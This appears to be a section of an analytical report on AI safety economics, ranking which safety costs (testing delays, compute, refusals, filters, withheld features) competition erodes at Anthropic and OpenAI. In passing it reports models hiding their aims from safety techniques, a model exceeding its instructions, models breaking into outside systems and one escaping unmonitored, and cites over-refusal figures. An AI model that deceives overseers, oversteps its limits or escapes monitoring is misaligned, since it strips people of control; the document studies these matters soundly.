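Anthropic shareholders who object to a safety cost can't vote it down. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board.

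Anthropic's public shareholders get a vote with each share, but the founders can outvote all of them. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) therefore overstates only slightly when it concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice". The founders' voting control also limits investors who want more safety. Anthropic told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose, and they cannot force it to try harder.

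OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, and Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027. Its private investors may know more, but everyone else relies on its blog posts and on reporting. These sources give a few figures, such as the 20 per cent that monitoring added to some of its compute, but no total for safety spending or the cost of its training pauses.

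### Why accounts hide the safety budget

Company accounts group spending by broad purpose, such as serving customers, research and development, and sales. Safety researchers' pay and the chips they use normally fall under research. An investor who knows that total still has one equation with two unknowns:

research costs = safety work + everything else

The table shows two invented developers with the same reported costs.

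| | Careful developer | Hurried developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research and testing | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Other research and training | $4.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Research costs in the accounts | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

The hurried developer has $0.9 billion more to spend on improving its model. Investors will notice the improvement, but they have no figure that would lead them to ask about the testing.

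Growth in research spending also hides cuts to safety. If the careful developer's research costs doubled to $10 billion while its safety spending fell to $0.8 billion, safety would drop from 20 to 8 per cent of the total, but an investor would see only that research costs had doubled.

The compute that filters use is part of the cost of serving customers, so it affects a developer's profit margin. The margin improves when the developer replaces a filter that adds 23.7 per cent to compute with one that adds 1 per cent, and would improve slightly more if the developer switched the filter off. Cheaper chips would also improve it, so outsiders can't tell from the margin which of these happened.

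A separate line for safety would only partly solve this. The company would need a rule for dividing shared compute and mixed training runs, and it could raise the figure by changing the rule, as with safety headcount. An auditor could more easily check a narrower figure, such as the compute used for tests before each release.

No accounting rule puts the sales lost to delays and withheld products in a company's accounts. Accounts record the sales a company made, not those that GPT-6.1 Astra or an earlier release of Claude Mythos Preview would have brought in.

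### What rivals can infer

Competing developers can find out more because they have the skills and money to buy access to a model on the day it appears and run their own tests. But they don't have the version without safety training, so they can measure how good the product is but not how much performance the developer gave up. Anthropic made an exception when it published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and for the same model with looser filters.

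Refusals are easier to measure from outside. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat pieces of text, counted any reply that left the text out as a refusal, and calculated the percentage refused for each topic. DeepSeek often refused with an error code and the message "Content Exists Risk". Other refusals were ordinary sentences, which the researchers found using a list of typical phrases from the first round of replies.

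A rival could do the same with questions about chemistry or hacking and repeat the test every week. A sudden fall in refusals would show that the developer being tested had loosened a filter or made it more precise. To tell these apart, the rival would need to include some requests that any careful developer should refuse. The list of phrases used to detect refusals would need regular updating, since a model can start refusing in new words.

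Outsiders can see when a model was released, but not when its developer planned to release it. A developer that releases models eight weeks apart may have trained for six weeks and tested for two, or trained for eight and tested during training. Safety documents help outsiders work out the schedule when they list the tests and the versions tested, though some have been published weeks after the product. Published methods also reveal operating costs, as when Anthropic's papers on its filters showed other developers roughly what the filters cost to run and how to build similar ones.

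People who change jobs know things that aren't in any document, such as whether managers turned down requests for computing power. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, and their knowledge goes out of date. Still, the public account of OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge comes almost entirely from people who knew the team.

Even written standards can change without competitors noticing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. The main list of policy changes did not mention the revision to this commitment, though a linked document marking every edit did. Anthropic replied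 that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define the level's capability thresholds.

Rivals can't see how much testing a competitor skipped. A safety document lists the tests the company ran, and a model that passed thorough testing looks the same on release day as one that nobody tested.

In the search model from the section on testing time, the difference between a careful developer and a hurried one emerges slowly. Suppose one AI model in ten has a dangerous ability when training ends. A team that tests for six months misses it 5 per cent of the time, and a team that tests for one week misses it 89 per cent of the time. The careful developer therefore releases a flawed model 0.5 per cent of the time, and the hurried one 8.9 per cent.

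Suppose also that every missed flaw causes a public incident, and that a rival initially thinks a competitor is equally likely to be careful or hurried. After one release without an incident, the rival should put the chance that the competitor is careful at 52 per cent. After ten such releases, the chance is still only 71 per cent. In reality many flaws never cause a public incident, so the rival would learn even more slowly.

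### Five costs and three audiences

| Cost | Users | Investors | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance loss | Partly. Refusals are obvious (an 8% win rate in Arena votes, against 36%), but slightly worse answers are not | Hardly. Anthropic warned that safety "could slow" its gains and gave no figure | Partly. They can test the product but not the version without safety training |
| Delay | Only when announced, like the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly. Anthropic disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" | Partly. They know the release date but not the planned one |
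| Development cost | No. Testing time and staff reach users only through leaks | No. It is part of research costs | Roughly, through published tests and former staff, but not what the developer skipped |
| Operating cost | They see the price and the wait but not the cause | No. It is part of the cost of serving customers | When published, as with about 1% for Anthropic's latest filter |
| Withheld feature | Yes, when the model refuses or hands over to a weaker one | They know that it exists but not what sales it cost | Yes. They can see the gap and offer the feature themselves |

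### When visible care pays

A developer can lose a customer who sees a refusal, but it may win business or staff when a bank or a job applicant sees a safeguard. Customers run into refusals on their own, while the developer has to publicise the care it takes.

Suppose a stricter filter costs the hypothetical developer $100,000 a month in margin from people who leave. It would also attract cautious business customers worth $300,000 a month if all of them knew about it. If a fraction q of them do, the filter changes the margin by

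q × $300,000 − $100,000

The developer gains only if more than a third of those buyers hear about the filter. Almost no buyers will know about safety work that outsiders can't observe, such as a longer round of testing, unless the company gives them evidence of it.

Amodei has built much of Anthropic's strategy on the hope that visible care will be rewarded. He calls the process a "Race to the Top", and it works partly through recruits. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks the same sometimes happens through customers and the media. He also expects competitors to copy published safety methods, and detailed analyses of the risks to help the public supervise the industry better.

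The argument is plausible for recruits, since there are few top researchers and they can choose where to work. Amodei's claim about customers is weaker, since he says only "sometimes". Anthropic's shares rose on the day he announced the training delay, but too much else happened that day to tell whether investors reward caution.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. Other companies feel more pressure to copy the leader than to copy a company further back, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy lowers total risk only if the benefits of the practices that spread outweigh the time everyone loses to faster competition, and he doesn't estimate either.

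Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that "responsible AI company" was always a market position. It points out that Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation, and that investors valued it at $965 billion by May. The blog does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and Anthropic's sales were growing very fast. But investors evidently did not punish Anthropic for dropping its best-known promise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they pay for visible restraint.

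The State of AI similarly describes Anthropic's warnings about existential risk as product differentiation that had few drawbacks for the company for five years. A researcher named Coxon joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and later resigned. He said that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. His case supports Amodei's account of why people join Anthropic and the critics' account of what they find there.

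Job candidates can cite only the safety practices they know about. An applicant can tell OpenAI that Anthropic gives outside evaluators access, and OpenAI has since agreed to do the same. But applicants can't tell whether Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute on safety, because the company does not publish that figure. Competition for talent can therefore spread published policies and evaluation programmes much more easily than longer tests or larger safety teams.

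Outside evaluators could reduce this difference by reporting the hidden costs too. They could publish how many days each round of tests lasted, which tests the company dropped and how many people did the work. Applicants and business buyers could then compare developers, and a developer that tested for longer could get credit for it.

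## Which safety costs competition wears away first

A developer that falls behind a rival can shorten its testing, loosen its filters or give its safety researchers fewer chips. Three arguments lead to different conclusions about which it will do first.

### Three predictions

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike imagines several companies with equally capable pretrained models. If one company's model loses some coding ability to alignment training, customers who write code have a reason to move to a less careful competitor, and API customers can switch easily. The careful company must then drop the measure or lose sales. If Leike is right, competition first wears away the costs that customers notice, which are lost performance, withheld features and any operating cost large enough to raise the price.

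Economics gives a reason to expect developers to cut hidden safety costs first, because cutting them brings no penalty. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays a teacher for exam results, the teacher will spend more time on exam practice and less on encouraging curiosity, which exams do not measure. Strong rewards for the measured task can therefore do harm, and a fixed salary may work better. Customers and investors are in the school's position, because they can reward an AI developer for ability, which they can test, but not for safety checks they never hear about.

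Suppose a developer divides 100 people between improving its model and testing it for dangers. Each extra person adds less than the one before, so the developer's reward for each task grows with the square root of the number of people on it. With x people improving the model, it earns

a√x + b√(100 − x)

where a is the reward for ability and b is the reward for testing. It earns most when x / (100 − x) = (a/b)².

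| Situation | a | b | People testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders reward both tasks equally | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Outsiders notice a third of the testing | 1 | 1/3 | 10 |
| The same, but rivalry doubles the reward for ability | 2 | 1/3 | About 3 |
| Rivalry doubles the reward for both | 2 | 2 | 50 |

In this model, competition draws people away from testing only if it raises the reward for work on ability more than the reward for testing. The model leaves out two things that would keep more people on testing: some staff care about testing for its own sake, and a missed danger that later causes an incident would harm the company.

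The calendar prediction is that developers will cut delay first, whether or not outsiders can see it, because they compete on release dates week by week. Leike notes that each day of delay costs money if customers would already pay for the unaligned model. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, writes that new models seem to be key to Anthropic's growth. For the hypothetical developer from the first section, releasing a week earlier is worth about $2 million in margin. Anthropic's 2026 filter would cost that developer $100,000 a month, so a week of testing costs about as much as 20 months of filtering.

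### Cheaper safety or less safety

Erosion means doing less safety work under competitive pressure, but a safety cost can also fall because the work becomes more efficient. The extra compute for Anthropic's filters fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, a drop of 96 per cent. Anthropic published attack results for both generations of the filter, and the one that uses less compute was at least not much weaker, so this drop counts as a gain in efficiency. OpenAI's testing time also fell by about 96 per cent, from six months for GPT-4 to one week of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o. That drop may be efficiency or erosion, because nobody has published a comparison of how many dangerous abilities testers find in one week and in six months.

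OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge fits neither description, because the Superalignment team never had the promised compute and so could not lose it. The team did less safety work than OpenAI had promised, but not necessarily less than before.

The same amount of safety work can also become less effective as models improve. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models now get around some safety techniques more easily, for example by hiding their aims, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company adds that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". A developer that spends the same two weeks testing each new model could therefore be testing each one less effectively than the last.

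Competition does not cause every safety cut. Leike points out that a company with no rivals would still avoid expensive alignment techniques, because customers pay less for a weaker model and each delay postpones revenue.

### Costs that customers notice

Developers work hardest to reduce the safety costs their customers complain about. Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent within about two months of launching Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor. OpenAI reversed most of InstructGPT's drop in test scores before publishing the results. These changes mostly removed false alarms and side effects, though the claim that Fable 5.2 kept the same level of protection comes only from Anthropic.

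Price competition should put similar pressure on operating costs. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September, Yeni Şafak reports. If the hypothetical developer cut its price by 20 per cent, from 2 cents a request to 1.6, its margin would fall from 1 cent to 0.6. The 2025 filter would then take 40 per cent of the margin instead of 24 per cent, and managers would be tempted to switch it off. The 2026 filter would take less than 2 per cent, giving them less reason to do so.

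Withholding features became more common in 2026, although the practice should have disappeared quickly if buyers decided what developers released. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities.

Anthropic also refused to let the US government, a very large customer, use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump announced in February that he had ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Nolan reports. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. These limits are as much about ethics as about safety, but they show that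 a developer can keep a restriction that costs it sales.

The buyer prediction is more accurate about what happens during training. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up on tasks less easily, which customers want, but it also went beyond its instructions more often. OpenAI noticed this and did not release the model. A company with weaker tests might not have noticed.

### Costs that outsiders cannot see

The two clearest signs of erosion concern work that customers never see. Testing time fell and, according to insiders, so did the resources for testing. The Superalignment team's requests for chips were repeatedly refused.

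OpenAI's July incident belongs with them, though the company probably failed to monitor the model that escaped more through misjudgement than to save resources. Internal monitoring is still easy to leave out, because no customer will ask about it.

Secrecy can also reduce ordinary product quality. The blog Tech Trenches reports that Claude Code's default reasoning effort was lowered from high to medium from 4 March to 7 April 2026, with only a notice inside the product. An AI director at the chipmaker AMD analysed 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. The blog doesn't establish why Anthropic made the change. A determined customer could detect the drop by counting characters, but customers have no similar way to detect that a developer skipped safety tests.

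Two facts count against the secrecy prediction. Anthropic publicly dropped its pause pledge, although the prediction implies that a public promise should be among the last things to go. But the pledge had not yet required any sacrifice, and investors barely reacted when it was dropped, so perhaps they saw it without valuing it. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026, months before it disclosed any incident, although few customers would have noticed if those engineers had stayed on product work.

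### The delays of late 2026

Testing and pausing training both take calendar time, but companies treated them differently. OpenAI shortened its testing between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 it stopped training twice and shelved a finished model, and Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks. The prediction that competition first wears away the safety measures that take calendar time can't explain both the shorter testing and the pauses.

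The secrecy prediction explains the difference better, since companies can get credit for an announced pause but not for an extra week of testing that nobody hears about. It isn't a complete explanation, because OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own models, and it would have had to do something even if nobody was watching. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's pretraining delay.

Anthropic may also have lost less from the delay than it seems. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

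| Measure | Median effect in the group's model |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months later, and 3.5 to 5 months later |

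Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The two waits are assumed to apply to every new model throughout the period, so their effects add up, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and researchers can keep improving their methods during it.

This is consistent with Amodei's view that six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead, because a company can lose six weeks of its commercial lead while overall AI progress slows by only a few days. For Anthropic's business, the delay is still evidence against the calendar prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the company will accept a large slowdown in research.

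UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said a second postponement in January was possible. That delay would cost far more than the first if a rival's new model was already on sale.

### A provisional ranking

The table ranks the five costs by how readily competition seems to turn them into less safety work, starting with the most vulnerable.

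| Rank | Cost | What fell | Cheaper safety, or less? | Evidence of erosion | Main case against this rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Delay | Testing before release, from months to days | Probably both | Moderate: several insiders at one company, one figure confirmed | The pauses of late 2026 |
| 2 | Development cost | Compute for the Superalignment team, against the pledge | Less than promised | Moderate for that team, weak in general | Anthropic's reassignment of engineers |
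| 3 | Performance loss | Test scores lost to alignment training; false refusals | Mostly cheaper | Weak | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back |
| 4 | Withheld feature | Blocks on biology and hacking questions | Mostly cheaper, through more precise filters | Weak | Open models, which may soon offer the same abilities |
| 5 | Operating cost | Compute for filters, from 23.7 to about 1 per cent | Cheaper | Little, at one company | OpenAI's unmonitored model in July |

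Delay ranks first only because of routine testing. The announced pauses alone would rank near the bottom, and a six-entry ranking would list the two separately. Delay and development cost could easily swap places, since testing also takes staff and compute, and the insiders complained about a shortage of both time and resources.

Withheld features are the safety cost most vulnerable to competition. The restrictions are fairly stable while the leading developers all limit the same abilities, but open models are only about four months behind. Once anyone can download a model that writes working attacks, a developer that blocks the same work still loses sales but prevents less harm. OpenAI's adjustment clause allows it to lower its safeguards in roughly that situation, subject to conditions.

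Operating cost comes last because the best-documented filter became so cheap to run that dropping it would save little. This may not hold for monitoring AI agents, which added roughly 20 per cent to the compute OpenAI used for the monitored work. If that figure doesn't fall, internal monitoring could be one of the first things a hurried company cuts.

### What pushed the other way in 2026

Incidents pushed companies hardest toward safety work. In the two-task model, a break-in raises the reward for testing because it shows outsiders what work a company skipped. NDTV reports that Anthropic suspended some hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments after its models reached outside systems. The effect of an incident probably fades, and suspending the evaluations also reduced testing.

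The speed of AI progress alarmed some of the people in charge. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks worse. He wanted to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up.

Staff pressure is harder to trace. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that worry about existential risk exists "within our organization", and Amodei credits recruits with spreading good practices between companies. Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most directors, according to Mowshowitz, though employees' special shares carry votes on only a few matters.

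The US government has both strengthened and weakened developers' incentives to invest in safety. It took Fable 5 off the market over a weakness in its safeguards, which gave every developer a commercial reason to test filters before launch. It also punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses. According to Amodei, the White House accord that leading companies signed in September includes steps similar to his own, but it is voluntary. He thinks only a law would ensure that every developer complies.

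Investors have given Anthropic enough money to be careful, though they have not asked it to be. The company had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, and raised another $81.3 billion in November. The middle estimate of the cost of a six-week release delay was $0.77 billion, less than 1 per cent of the June figure. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so they would have to press for speed through their contracts.

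Those contracts are the main reason to doubt that the restraint will last. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Azhar thinks its prospectus leaves open whether the company can grow fast enough to pay. Anthropic can easily afford a six-week pause, but not several slow years while rivals release new models. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting "that capability could outpace safety".

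Insurance won't fill the gap either. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. People who have no contract with the company would therefore bear part of the worst losses, so neither shareholders nor insurers have a full financial reason to prevent them.

### Should one company pause alone?

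People who accept all this still disagree about whether a careful developer should stop by itself. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called that a pledge it would never have to keep. The November delays don't depend on what rivals do, though Anthropic alone decides when they end.

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Anthropic had already argued in February that if careful companies stop, careless ones set the pace.

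Supporters of a unilateral pause reply that this overrates the value of having a careful company in front. If alignment is easy for anyone with a capable enough AI, whoever takes the lead will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If it is extremely hard, Anthropic's lead won't save anybody. The reply is right in both of these cases, but it fails if alignment is possible only for a developer that takes more care than the market rewards, which is the situation Anthropic's whole strategy assumes.

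A pause could also work as a signal. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, governments took notice, and the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. Supporters think a three-month halt, verified by outsiders, would put far more pressure on OpenAI and Google.

Opponents answer that a company can send this signal only once. Mythos Preview had a specific ability that others could test, and Anthropic could release a filtered version when it was ready. A halt over a general fear of losing control has no such end point. If Anthropic resumed after three months with little to show, politicians might take its next warning less seriously. Opponents think Anthropic should wait to halt until researchers at several companies share the worry, and meanwhile use its market position to argue for rules.

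Lifland sees more options than pausing alone or carrying on. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. It then wants negotiations for an international slowdown. It would have research and development resume only if those fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

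Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and his essay says little about international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. If it takes five, a three-month lead over US rivals covers 5 per cent of the time and a six- to 12-month lead over China covers 10 to 20 per cent. A single company could then use up its entire lead and still need everyone else to slow down. If it takes one year, the lead over China might be nearly enough, and the US developers would mainly have to restrain one another.

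### How far the evidence goes

Almost all of these cases come from two companies. The evidence on Google is mostly its release dates and a late safety report, and there is almost none on Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. If the companies that say the least about safety also cut it the most, the worst cuts are missing from this record.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic described its cheaper filter in detail because the results were good. A company that had quietly weakened a filter would have no reason to write a paper about it, so operating cost may rank low partly because such cases go unpublished.

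The public learns of cuts to hidden work mainly when insiders talk. Suppose ten developers shorten their testing and ten loosen their refusals. Outsiders could detect all ten changes in refusals by sending the same questions every week, but might learn of only one shortened test, from a former employee. Hidden work ranks high in this section's order even though the public record undercounts cuts to it, which is some support for the order. But insiders are most likely to talk after a quarrel, as at OpenAI in 2024, and their accounts may make a bad year at one company look like a pattern.

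The models of 2026 were also far better than GPT-4o at breaking into real systems. Companies may have been more cautious that year because they had become better at resisting competition, or only because the danger had grown faster than the pressure to ignore it. One year of pauses is too little evidence to tell which.
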